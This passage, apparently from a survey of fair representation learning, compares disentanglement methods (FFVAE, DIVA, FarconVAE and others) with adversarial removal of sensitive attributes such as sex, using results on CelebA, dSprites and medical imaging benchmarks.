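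Accuracy falls only once the developer deletes b. The head can then no longer tell apart the 80 healthy women and 80 ill men at level 2, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 80%. If it flags level 2, it finds every ill patient but raises a false alarm for half of the healthy women. If it does not, it misses two thirds of the ill men. Both choices give perfect parity. Raising γ removes information about sex from z but lowers accuracy.

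Kim and Mnih define disentanglement as each coordinate matching one independently varying factor. They acknowledge that this definition does not allow for correlated factors and suits synthetic data better than most real data. Liu and colleagues make the same point about causally related factors. Removing the heart from an image also removes its ventricles, so the two cannot vary independently, however well an encoder separates them.

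### Experiments with the Flexibly Fair VAE

Creager and colleagues tested FFVAE much as Madras and colleagues had tested LAFTR. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict a new label from the frozen encoder's output, but first deleted the relevant coordinates. They compared FFVAE with a version without the independence term, and with β-VAE and FactorVAE, which do not use S in training. For β-VAE and FactorVAE, they deleted the coordinate that correlated most with the attribute.

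Creager and colleagues first tested FFVAE on *dSprites*, a dataset of small images of white shapes on black. They resampled the images so that shape was correlated with horizontal position, then treated shape and size as sensitive attributes and tried to predict position. Every method had high accuracy and a small parity gap when the sensitive attribute was size, which was unrelated to position. When it was shape, FFVAE removed almost all of the gap and lost very little accuracy, while no baseline reduced the gap by more than about 0.05. For combinations of shape and size, FFVAE matched or beat the baselines almost everywhere.

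They also tested how well each b coordinate isolated its attribute. Raising α made shape easier to predict from its own coordinate and harder to predict from the rest of the code. This fits the limit H(S₁|b₁) above, since the better b₁ predicts S₁, the less information about S₁ the other coordinates can hold. Raising γ improved the separation only when α was at least 300. With a small α, it made the separation worse, probably because training became unstable.

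Results on real data were weaker. *Communities and Crime* has about 120 statistics on each of 1,994 American neighbourhoods. The sensitive attributes were the share of Black residents, their average income and the share of residents who do not speak English well, and the label was the rate of violent crime. The sensitive attributes were correlated, which makes it hard to give each an independent coordinate. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the baselines at a given parity gap, but not for every combination of sensitive attributes. Creager and colleagues think the extra accuracy probably came from having seen S in training.

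The hardest test used *CelebA*, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The sensitive attributes were "chubby", "eyeglasses" and "male", and the task was to predict heavy make-up, which is strongly related to sex. Across 15 groups and pairs of attributes, neither FFVAE nor β-VAE was consistently better. For men without glasses, FFVAE was more accurate at every size of parity gap. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, FFVAE found no solution with a small gap. Training the classifier on the encoder's means instead of its noisy samples raised accuracy but widened the parity gap considerably. One possible reason, suggested by Cheng and colleagues' result, is that an independence penalty on the samples may leave the means dependent.

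FFVAE also needs labels for the sensitive attributes S in its training data. Creager later pointed out that it therefore can't be applied directly to today's large pre-trained models, because nobody can label these attributes for data on that scale.

### Separate blocks for domain and label

*DIVA*, the domain-invariant variational autoencoder (Ilse, Tomczak and colleagues, 2019), divides Z into three blocks: one for the domain, such as a hospital, one for the class (the label Y), such as a diagnosis, and one for the remaining variation. Separate encoders produce the blocks from X, and one decoder rebuilds X from all three. One classifier predicts the hospital from the domain block, and another predicts the diagnosis from the class block. At a new hospital, developers use only the class block and its classifier.

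DIVA uses a different prior for each block instead of an adversary. The prior on the domain block depends on the hospital, and the prior on the class block depends only on the diagnosis. If the encoder puts information about the scanner into the class block, the block's distribution moves away from its prior and the penalty rises. The same information adds less to the penalty in the domain block, whose prior already varies with the hospital. This encourages the encoder to keep information about the hospital out of the class block, but does not force it to.

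Ilse and colleagues tested DIVA on rotated handwritten digits, treating each rotation angle as a domain, and on images of blood cells that may carry malaria. DIVA outperformed recent methods on the digits, including domain-adversarial training. A version with one undivided latent space did worse than the version with three blocks. Because part of the objective is reconstruction, DIVA can also learn from unlabelled images, which improved its results further. This is useful in medicine, where images are plentiful but expert labels are expensive.

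The model draws the domain and the label independently, so it suits domains with similar base rates. Pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH differ so much that a class block that predicts pneumonia well will also reveal the hospital, as z revealed sex in the correlated case.

Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026) raise two further objections to DIVA in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*. DIVA has no term that directly stops a block from holding information that belongs in another. It also treats the blocks as independent, which may be true before the image is seen but is not true afterwards. For example, if X is the sum of two independent numbers and is known to be 3, learning that one number is 1 means that the other must be 2.

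DisCoVR has a shared block and a block for the condition, such as the hospital or the treatment. The decoders must rebuild X from both blocks together and also from the shared block alone, so the shared block cannot become empty. An adversary penalises information about the condition in the shared block. On synthetic data with deliberately noisy labels, the estimated mutual information between the two blocks was 0.336 for DIVA and 0.005 for DisCoVR. On photographs of faces with and without glasses, the images rebuilt from the shared block all had faint, intermediate glasses, whether or not the original face wore any, as expected if the block contains no information about glasses.

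DisCoVR still uses separate encoders for the two blocks, because modelling their dependence in full would take too much computation. Its adversary is usually a simple logistic regression that receives the rebuilt image instead of the block itself, so a stronger probe might detect the variable.

### Content and style

Medical imaging researchers often use a *content and style* split, which relies more on the network's architecture than on labels. The encoder turns a scan into a content map, which keeps the image's spatial layout, and a style vector, a short list of numbers with no spatial layout. The decoder combines them to rebuild the scan. Ideally, the map shows where each organ lies and the vector records the contrast and brightness that the scanner produced.

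The split between content and style suits tasks whose output should move with the image. If a tumour appears further to the left, the outline a model draws around it should move left too, but the outline should not change with the scanner. Developers therefore train the outlining model on the content map and withhold the style vector. They can also combine one patient's content with another hospital's style and check whether the anatomy in the resulting image stays the same.

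The architecture determines what is encoded as style, and S may not be part of it. A short style vector can easily encode differences in contrast across a whole image. But the metal token in the corner of Zech and colleagues' X-rays has a position, so the content map can store it, and the model can still use it to recognise the hospital. A patient's sex affects the size and outline of the chest, which are also content. Withholding the style vector would therefore do little to hide sex. Removing that information would require a labelled coordinate like those in FFVAE or an adversary on the content map.

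## Does disentanglement deliver fairness and generalisation?

The Flexibly Fair VAE and DIVA use labels to decide which coordinates hold S. Earlier methods such as β-VAE and FactorVAE were meant to separate the factors without labels, so developers would not have to record anyone's sex. A 2018 theorem shows that separating the factors without labels is impossible in general. Researchers have since found benefits, but they depend heavily on the data.

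### Why images alone cannot identify the factors

Suppose two factors produce every X-ray: z₁, the width of the chest, which is a strong clue to sex, and z₂, the density of the clouding in the lungs. Across patients, each follows a standard normal distribution, independently of the other. Now rotate the two axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The new coordinates are also independent standard normals, because the joint distribution of two such variables looks the same from every angle. A decoder that receives u₁ and u₂ can rotate them back and generate the same X-rays, with the same probabilities, as a decoder that receives z₁ and z₂. Both codes have a total correlation of zero, so penalising dependence does not favour the right one.

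Deleting u₁ would not hide sex. The remaining coordinate, u₂, still correlates at 0.71 with chest width and shares half a bit of information with it. The deletion would also remove half of the variation in clouding, which the diagnosis needs.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the same problem arises for any continuous distribution with two or more independent coordinates, not only the normal. There are infinitely many ways to mix the coordinates so that every new one depends on every old one and the overall distribution stays the same. With uniform coordinates, for example, one can transform each to a normal distribution, rotate them, and transform the results back to uniform.

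The theorem allows for methods that make assumptions, but they need assumptions about both the model, so that it settles on one code, and the data, so that this code matches the real factors. Liu and colleagues explain that a VAE's independent coordinates give it a built-in preference for axes like those of principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. If chest width and clouding happen to lie along those directions, a VAE may separate them.

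Locatello, Bauer and colleagues tested how often this works by training 12,600 models, covering six methods, six penalty strengths per method, 50 random seeds and seven datasets of simple images. On average, the method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights.

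Developers cannot easily identify the runs that happened to disentangle well, because computing a disentanglement score requires labels for the true factors. Measures that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably correlate with the scores. Settings that had worked best on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and the score stayed the same, but in only 54.9% when both changed. More disentangled codes also did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer labelled examples.

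### Fairness when nobody records S

Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, reused the 12,600 models to test whether disentanglement makes predictions fairer when S is never recorded. Without those records, nobody knows which coordinate encodes sex, so nobody can delete it. The hope is that if sex and disease are in different coordinates, a head trained to predict disease will ignore the coordinate for sex without being explicitly trained to.

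They took every pair of factors in each dataset, such as an object's shape and size, and treated one as Y and the other as S. For each pair, they trained a head on 10,000 labelled examples using gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees. This gave more than 90,000 heads.

Their measure of unfairness is the *total variation* between the predictions in each group and the predictions overall, averaged over the groups. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a head approves 70% of men and 40% of women, and the groups are equally large, it approves 55% of people overall. Each group differs from this by 15 percentage points, so the unfairness is 15%. With two groups of equal size, the score is half the demographic parity gap.

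On five of the seven datasets, unfairness reached 15% to 25%, even though S and Y were independent in all seven. A head that always predicted Y correctly would treat the groups alike, but the head sees only X or Z, which can mix the two factors. Suppose that half of all patients have pneumonia, regardless of sex, and that a crude X-ray shows a shadow if the patient is ill or is a man. A patient with a shadow then has a two-thirds chance of being ill, and a patient without one is healthy. A head that flags every shadow flags all the men and half the women. No encoder could fix this, because the image contains no other information. In the seven datasets, the images usually contain enough information to separate the factors, so the choice of encoder matters.

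Unfairness differed widely between models trained on the same dataset, and the more disentangled models were generally fairer. Higher values on five of the six disentanglement scores were associated with lower unfairness on every dataset. The association was strongest for *DCI disentanglement*, which is high when each coordinate of Z is useful for predicting only one factor.

Disentangled models also tended to be more accurate, so accuracy alone could explain the link between disentanglement and fairness. To check, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues compared each model with the five closest to it in accuracy, subtracting their average unfairness and disentanglement from its own. The correlation weakened but mostly remained. The exceptions included most of the scores on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, and two scores on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn objects in a room.

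They also found that picking the most accurate model is a simple way to choose a fairer one without knowing S. Among heads trained on different encoders for the same task, the most accurate was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. This result depends heavily on S and Y being independent. When they are, mistakes are the only source of unequal prediction rates, so greater accuracy usually brings greater parity. When S and Y are correlated, even a perfect head has a parity gap, so choosing the most accurate model no longer favours parity.

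### When the factors are correlated

Few real datasets have independent factors. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) give the example of foot length and body height in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. One can imagine either changing without the other, but in a collection of photographs tall people mostly have long feet.

They prove that when factors are correlated, the usual training objective favours entangled representations. Under a VAE's prior, the coordinates are independent. If one coordinate held height and another held foot length, the model would assign probability to short people with very long feet, who hardly ever appear in the data. This would leave less probability for realistic images, so the model would fit the data less well than it could. Only an entangled code can fit perfectly, for example one with a coordinate for overall size and another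 for departures from the usual proportions.

Träuble and colleagues then tested this on 4,260 models. They resampled images so that one pair of factors, such as object size and camera angle, was correlated and the other factors were independent. Their entanglement score measures how hard it is to separate two factors in Z. On Shapes3D, the score for size and angle was 0.08 with no correlation, and rose to 0.13, 0.26 and then 0.38 as they strengthened the correlation, while the typical score for other pairs stayed near 0.09. The effect was much smaller on dSprites, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17, and on MPI3D, a set of photographs of objects held by a robot arm, where it rose from 0.16 to 0.20.

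Unfairness also rose with the correlation. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all the factors, did not reveal the problem. A developer could therefore see a good overall score and miss that the two factors that matter, such as sex and disease, share coordinates.

### Supervision that restores the factors

A small number of labels can undo much of this entanglement. Träuble and colleagues found the two coordinates that held the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from them to the true values, and replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. On the most strongly correlated Shapes3D data, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labelled images, and to 0.15 with 10,000. Linear regression can fail for factors without a natural order, such as categories, where a small neural network works better.

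Pairs of images can replace labels altogether. In the version that Träuble and colleagues tested, the images in each pair differ in one factor, but no label identifies that factor. The method encodes both images and averages their values for the coordinates that appear unchanged, so that both images share them.

The rotated code from the X-ray example shows why this works. If two images differ only in chest width, by 1, then u₁ and u₂ both change by 0.71, and averaging either one damages the reconstruction. In the original code, z₂ does not change, so averaging it does no damage. Training therefore favours the original axes. With such pairs, models often reached a perfect DCI score however strong the correlation was, and the unfairness score dropped sharply, sometimes to zero.

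Other information can serve the same purpose. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, list methods that use a time stamp, such as an image's position in a video, or a label for the environment the image came from, such as a hospital. Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025), in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, use groups of driving-simulator images that share the value of one factor.

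Each of these methods needs its own assumptions about how the factors vary. Even when those assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only with infinite data from the training distribution, and it usually doesn't determine the order or sign of the coordinates. The unknown order and sign do little harm, because a developer can use a few labels to find the coordinate for sex. The restriction to the training distribution matters more when a model is used at a new hospital, where the data may be distributed differently.

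Pairs are also easier to get for some variables than for others. Two scans of one patient, taken on different machines on the same day, are a nearly ideal pair for removing scanner information. But as Träuble and colleagues note, it may be impossible to intervene on a person's sex or race, so developers can't get two images of one person that differ only in that attribute. For fairness, they will therefore usually need at least some labels for S.

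### New combinations and new values

A new hospital may combine familiar factors in an unfamiliar way, such as an old scanner with young patients, or it may have a scanner unlike any in the training data. If Z stores the scanner and the anatomy separately, it seems a model should at least cope with new combinations.

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested whether disentanglement helps models generalise by asking them to rebuild images left out of training. On dSprites, the easiest test left out one of 243 combinations of shape, size, rotation and position. A harder test left out every square in the right half of the image, although the model still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right. The hardest left out everything in the right half.

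Ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs all passed the easiest test and failed the other two, regardless of how disentangled they were. When asked for a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, and disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factors, which is perfect disentanglement, but it still could not draw the missing squares.

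This tests how well a model generates images, whereas a diagnostic model only needs to interpret them. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested interpretation by training classifiers on the codes of several VAEs to recognise shape and size, then showing them new combinations of the two. The classifiers did well on new images of familiar combinations, but on new combinations their accuracy was often no better than guessing.

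Schott and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 17 approaches and more than 2,000 models. The models had to predict the value of every factor, such as an object's colour or position. The test images contained new combinations of familiar values (composition), values between those in training (interpolation) or values beyond them (extrapolation). The table gives R² on MPI3D, in per cent. A perfect model scores 100, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

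| Model | Familiar conditions | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, no supervision | 79.4 | −6.2 | 10.9 | −9.9 |
| Ada-GVAE, image pairs | 64.5 | −3.3 | 9.5 | −3.6 |
| PCL, image pairs | 95.8 | 10.7 | 21.8 | −4.1 |
| Convolutional network, full labels | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| DenseNet, full labels | 100.0 | 44.0 | 54.6 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 99.8 | 23.8 | 43.6 | 54.1 |

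The disentangling methods did worse than the ordinary networks, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because their encoders were frozen before any labels were used. Image pairs help to identify the factors in the training data, but they did little to improve performance outside it. Disentangling models with higher DCI scores did better (a correlation of 0.63), but still worse than the ordinary networks.

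The results also depend on the dataset. On Shapes3D, where the floor, wall and object always appear in roughly the same place, 16 of the 17 approaches scored above 93 on composition, but none scored above 68 on extrapolation.

When a factor took a value outside the training range, models tended to predict a value within that range, closer to the training average. They usually still predicted the other factors correctly if only one was out of range. This is mildly encouraging for a hospital with a new scanner, because the model may still assess the lungs correctly even if it misjudges the scanner.

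Schott and colleagues also trained a small readout network on the true factors instead of an encoder's output. It scored above 99 on every test, so the failure must arise in the encoder, which gives unfamiliar images the wrong codes.

In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) tested the predictor's and the encoder's generalisation separately. They trained 1,080 VAEs on a million simulated images of a robot finger and a coloured cube, and trained predictors for the finger's joint angles and the cube's position and rotation. In one test, the encoder was trained on eight cube colours but the predictor only on red cubes. More disentangled encoders gave clearly lower errors on the other seven colours, especially with decision trees, which examine one coordinate at a time. In a harder test, the encoder was also given colours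 it wasn't trained on, and disentanglement helped much less. On photographs of a real robot, it made almost no difference. Adding noise to the training images helped more.

The easier test resembles domain adaptation and the harder one domain generalisation, so disentanglement is more likely to help a developer who can get unlabelled images from the new hospital. Even then, the developer would probably need pairs or labels, since only models trained with pairs became highly disentangled in this study.

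### Linear, orthogonal factors

Researchers still dispute whether disentanglement helps models generalise to new combinations of factors. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) points out that Montero's group studied only unsupervised models and models that store each object in its own slot. It also criticises tests that leave out a single corner of the possible combinations, because a test image can then share all but one of its relevant factors with a training image. Passing such a test may be weak evidence of how a model handles harder cases.

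*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) offers one explanation for the failures. Models with a slot for each object still failed to draw familiar shapes at new rotations, apparently because a rotated edge contains small pixel patterns that the decoder has never produced. They succeeded on a new dataset where rotation only rearranged familiar parts. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) likewise treats interacting factors, where one changes how another appears, as the hard case for existing methods.

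Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, reverse the question. They assume that a model does recognise new combinations and work out what its representation must then look like. The model is a fixed encoder with a linear head, trained by gradient descent on a cross-entropy loss to recognise k yes-or-no concepts. The head must satisfy two main conditions:

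- After training on any permitted set of combinations, it classifies all 2ᵏ combinations correctly.
- It gives the same probabilities whichever permitted set it was trained on.

The proof covers two rules about which sets of combinations are permitted. One allows any set with just over half of the combinations. The other allows a starting combination plus one more for each concept, in which only that concept changes. With ten concepts, there are 1,024 combinations, and the permitted sets contain 513 under the first rule and 11 under the second.

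Under either rule, Z must be a sum with one term per concept. With sex and pneumonia as the concepts,

Z(sex, disease) = a(sex) + b(disease).

The step from healthy to ill, b(ill) − b(healthy), is therefore the same for women and men. It must also be perpendicular to the step from woman to man. In this ideal case, deleting the direction for sex makes Z identical for women and men with the same diagnosis and leaves the pneumonia signal intact.

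This is a weaker requirement than the disentanglement that β-VAE was meant to achieve, because the directions don't have to line up with the coordinates of Z. Rotating the whole space preserves every angle, and a linear head can rotate its weights to match. The ambiguity in the 2018 theorem therefore doesn't make the head's predictions worse. But a developer who wants to delete the direction for sex still needs labels to find it.

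Uselis and colleagues looked for this structure in CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images paired with text, and DINO, which learns from images alone. They found it in part, with approximate sums and directions for different concepts nearly at right angles. Models closer to the ideal also recognised unseen combinations more accurately. The theorem shows that generalisation implies this geometry, not the reverse, and the accuracy result is a correlation, so neither establishes that forcing the geometry on a model would make it generalise.

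The second condition is also an idealisation, because heads trained on different data rarely give identical probabilities. If the sums are only approximate, deleting one direction can leave traces of the concept elsewhere in Z. This would be consistent with Askari and Golnari's finding that some information about sex survived linear erasure.

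## Adversarial removal or disentanglement: what does each give up?

Adversarial training tries to erase S from Z, while disentanglement moves S into coordinates that developers can withhold from the head. No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to tune both with equal care on the same data, which makes it harder to choose between them. Recent studies either leave out one approach or copy its scores from earlier papers.

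### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The most carefully tuned recent benchmark includes an adversarial method, LAFTR, but no disentanglement method. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared ordinary training with 13 alternatives on seven image datasets, using more than 10,000 GPU hours to search for the best settings for every method on every dataset. LAFTR improved test results for both groups on three datasets. On three others, it helped the group that ordinary training already served better and hurt the other group. RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and does not use S, helped both groups on all seven.

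Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, report that an adversarial method beats disentanglement. Their encoder outputs a target block for the label and a residual block for S, which is discarded after training. An adversary is trained to predict S from the target block, while the encoder is trained to keep the adversary's predictions uncertain. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender as S, this gave 98% accuracy and an equalised odds gap of 2 percentage points, compared with 89% and 7 points for the Flexibly Fair VAE. But they took the scores for the competing methods from a 2024 paper, so the methods were not tuned together.

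The ranking also depends on the criterion. Klein and Nabi's method had a demographic parity gap of 14 points on CelebA, tied for the widest of seven methods and twice that of the Flexibly Fair VAE. High accuracy alone could produce this pattern, because a perfect classifier has no equalised odds gap but its parity gap equals the difference in base rates. The gap also means that the target block still carries information about gender, since guessing gender from the predictions alone would be right 57% of the time, averaged over the two groups.

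Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare their disentanglement method, CAD-VAE, only with other disentanglement methods. CAD-VAE adds a block for information that the label and S share. When they copied the blocks for S and the shared information from one face to another, the decoder added make-up to women and moustaches to men. The head that predicts smiling can use the shared block, so CAD-VAE does not aim for demographic parity. On the same CelebA task, it had 92.3% accuracy, an equalised odds gap of 2.1 points and a parity gap of 11.2 points.

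Disentanglement methods can also use adversarial training. CAD-VAE trains a classifier to predict S from the label block, then adjusts the encoder to make that classifier uncertain, much as Roy and Boddeti do in adversarial training. Klein and Nabi's split also depends heavily on an adversary. In a test where S was the celebrity's identity, a probe identified the celebrity from the target block 75.1% of the time without the adversary and less than 1% of the time with it. The adversary lowered accuracy by one point. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that uses neither a variational autoencoder nor an adversary, partly to avoid unstable training.

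### Both approaches under one protocol

The fairest direct comparison is an older study, *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), which trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical imaging datasets, including X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. It tested two disentanglement methods and three adversarial methods, including LAFTR and the conditional adversaries of Zhao and colleagues. Every method used the same type of network, three random seeds and the same rule for selecting settings.

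None of the five methods significantly beat ordinary training on overall AUROC, AUROC for the worst-served group, or the gap between groups, either on new images from the training dataset or on images from a different one. This does not prove that the methods are equal to ordinary training, but any advantage was too small or inconsistent to show up across ten datasets.

The rule for selecting settings mattered more. Zong and colleagues compared three selection rules on models trained in the ordinary way. Selecting for the worst-served group's performance instead of overall performance significantly raised that group's AUROC without significantly lowering overall AUROC. A study that selects its own method for fairness and its baseline for accuracy can therefore report a fairness gain that the method did not cause.

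MEDFAIR did not measure leakage or demographic parity, and it removed only one attribute at a time.

### Orthogonal blocks

*Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations* (Sarhan, Navab and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the disentanglement methods in MEDFAIR. The method also divides Z into a target block and a sensitive block, each with noise as in a VAE, but it has no decoder. In two dimensions, the target block's prior has mean (1, 0) and the sensitive block's has mean (0, 1), so the usual VAE penalty pulls the blocks towards perpendicular directions. A classifier learns to predict S from the sensitive block, and the encoder is trained to make the same classifier output equal probabilities when given the target block.

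This avoids the contest that makes adversarial training unstable, but it is a weaker test. The classifier never trains to find S in the target block, so the encoder could keep S there in a form the classifier has not learned to detect. Perpendicular means do not guarantee independence either, as Sarhan and colleagues acknowledge. In most cases, neither constraint alone hid S noticeably better than training a second classifier for S alongside the first, but combining the two constraints worked better.

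Sarhan and colleagues compared their method with two adversarial methods on photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the label was whether the object was living, and S was its class, one of ten. On CIFAR-100, the label was one of 20 broad categories, and S was one of 100 classes. The table gives accuracy on the label and a probe's accuracy on S, in per cent, at the settings where the methods' label accuracies were closest.

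| Method | CIFAR-10: label | CIFAR-10: S | CIFAR-100: label | CIFAR-100: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues (adversary) | 97.4 | 20.6 | 70.4 | 14.8 |
| Roy and Boddeti (adversary) | 96.8 | 21.1 | 70.5 | 16.4 |
| Sarhan and colleagues | 97.3 | 19.1 | 70.7 | 14.5 |

These differences are small, and the label itself explains most of the leakage. CIFAR-10 has six kinds of living thing and four kinds of vehicle, so someone who knows only whether an object is living can guess its kind correctly 20% of the time. In CIFAR-100, each broad category has five kinds, so if a probe can recover the category from Z 71% of the time, it can guess the kind correctly about 14% of the time. All three methods are already close to these minimums.

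Klein and Nabi, who also use CIFAR-100, describe the ideal as 100% accuracy on the category and 1% on the kind. No method can achieve both, because anyone who knows the category for certain can guess the kind correctly 20% of the time.

### FarconVAE

*Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement* (Kim et al., 2022) replaces the adversary with comparisons between pairs of examples. Its method, FarconVAE, pairs each training example with one that has the same label but a different S, such as a woman and a man who both have pneumonia. The partner can be a similar real example or a copy with S changed.

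Let D be the distance between two blocks' distributions, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over both directions. Training minimises D between the pair's target blocks. It also minimises a similarity score k(D) for three other comparisons, which pushes apart the pair's sensitive blocks and separates each example's target block from its own sensitive block. Oh and colleagues tried k(D) = 1/(1 + D) and k(D) = e^(−D). At D = 3 these equal 0.25 and 0.05, so the first usually keeps pushing blocks apart after the second has almost stopped. They found that the first can overfit small or noisy datasets.

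The decoder must also rebuild each example from its own sensitive block and its partner's target block. This discourages the encoder from putting anything in the target block that the partner does not share.

Oh and colleagues compared FarconVAE with earlier methods on the 1994 census records (Adult), credit records of 1,000 German bank customers, and faces lit from five directions. S is sex in the first two datasets and the direction of the light in the third. The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent, with a linear probe used to predict S.

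| Method | Adult: label | Adult: S | German: label | German: S | Faces: label | Faces: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 84.5 | 68.6 | 80.1 | 51.7 | 89.8 | 8.7 |
| Roy and Boddeti | 84.5 | 67.9 | 78.8 | 49.3 | 90.0 | 8.7 |
| Sarhan and colleagues | 84.4 | 68.9 | 78.1 | 53.6 | 85.1 | 14.8 |
| FarconVAE, k(D) = e^(−D) | 84.7 | 67.4 | 83.2 | 49.8 | 91.0 | 18.1 |

FarconVAE predicted the label best on all three datasets, though by only 0.2 points on Adult. The leakage results are less clear. Oh and colleagues compare the probe's accuracy on Adult with a 50% baseline, but always guessing "man" is right about 67% of the time, and every method is close to that. On faces, the probe's 8.7% accuracy for the adversarial methods is hard to interpret because it is below the 20% expected from guessing.

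On faces, the probe's accuracy had a standard deviation across runs of 13.3 points for this version of FarconVAE and 1.8 points for each adversarial method. These results therefore also don't show that FarconVAE has the greater stability that was a reason for dropping the adversary.

For domain generalisation, Oh and colleagues trained FarconVAE on the frozen features of other methods. On Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses at test time, test accuracy was 16.9% with ordinary training, 66.3% with invariant risk minimisation and 70.4% after adding FarconVAE. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which mostly match the bird's habitat in training. On this dataset, they added FarconVAE to Group-DRO, which focuses training on the group the model performs worst on. This raised average accuracy from 90.2% to 95.0% and worst-group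 accuracy from 86.0% to 91.7%.

The tests had no domain-adversarial baseline, so these gains do not show that disentanglement beats adversarial training. FarconVAE also had more information than invariant risk minimisation on Colored MNIST, because it used the colour of each training image, while invariant risk minimisation requires only the training set the image came from. In both tests, S was the shortcut and not a domain such as a hospital, so a developer who cannot identify the shortcut could not repeat these tests.

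On Colored MNIST, a probe on the target block recovered colour only 35.1% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. This is about what one would expect if the block carried only the label. A probe trained on the training images would learn to guess colour from the label, but colour and label match in only 10% of the test images. If the block gives the right label 70% of the time, the probe would guess colour correctly about 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34% of the time.

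The loss of accuracy was larger in a test on the language model BERT. Oh and colleagues measured how strongly its sentence representations associated gender with topics such as careers and family. After BERT had been fine-tuned to classify sentiment, FarconVAE cut the average strength of these associations from 0.291 to 0.103, but accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.5%.

FarconVAE's encoder also takes the label as an input. A new patient's label is unknown, so an ordinary classifier must predict it first, and any bias in that classifier can enter Z. Because the examples in each pair share a label, the method aims for class-conditional invariance, not demographic parity.

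### One method, several scores

Several of these papers report very different results for Roy and Boddeti's adversarial method on the same data. On the German credit records, a probe predicts S with 72.7% accuracy in Sarhan and colleagues' paper, 80% in Klein and Nabi's and 49.3% in Oh and colleagues'. On the lit faces, Roy and Boddeti reported 40%, Klein and Nabi list 57% and Oh and colleagues measured 8.7%.

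The rankings also change between papers. Sarhan and colleagues reported that their method recognised faces under different lighting better than both adversarial methods, but in Oh and colleagues' experiment the same method was almost five points behind them. Sarhan and colleagues' probe was a network with two hidden layers, while Oh and colleagues used a linear classifier, and there were only 190 training images of faces. A lead of one or two points in any of these papers is therefore weak evidence for either approach.

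### Learned weights against LAFTR

*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2019) lets the user set a limit on I(Z;S) instead of choosing λ. The method keeps as much information about X as it can within that limit, raising λ during training whenever I(Z;S) exceeds it. The paper shows that LAFTR optimises approximately the same objective with a fixed λ, so its users must train with several values of λ to reach a given limit.

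Song and colleagues compared their method with their own fixed-weight version, not with LAFTR itself. They tried 25 combinations of fixed weights, and a single run with learned weights kept more information about X while respecting the limit. This is evidence for learning λ but not for either approach, because both versions contain a decoder and an adversary.

They also ruled out LAFTR for health records with 18 groups (nine age bands for each sex), because its loss compares only two groups. Adversarial training can avoid this limit by using a cross-entropy adversary, which can handle any number of groups.

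The method can limit I(Z;S) in two ways. The VAE penalty guarantees an upper bound but also restricts the information Z can hold about X. The adversary restricts that information less, but its bound is valid only if the adversary is optimal.

### What each method needs

| | LAFTR | Flexibly Fair VAE | Sarhan and colleagues | FarconVAE | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in training | S, and Y for equalised odds | S | S and Y | S and Y | S |
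| Inputs for a new person | X | X | X | X and a predicted Y | X and S |
| When users choose what to remove | Before training | After training, from a list | Before training | Before training | Before training |
| Several attributes | One encoder per choice | Any subset of the list | Not tested | Not tested | One adversary for all combinations |
| Adversary | Yes | Yes, to separate the blocks | No | No | Yes |
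| Rebuilds the input | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The clearest difference is that only the Flexibly Fair VAE lets users choose after training which attributes to remove. This doesn't help a developer who knows before training which attribute to remove, and who must still trust that the attribute stayed in its own coordinate.

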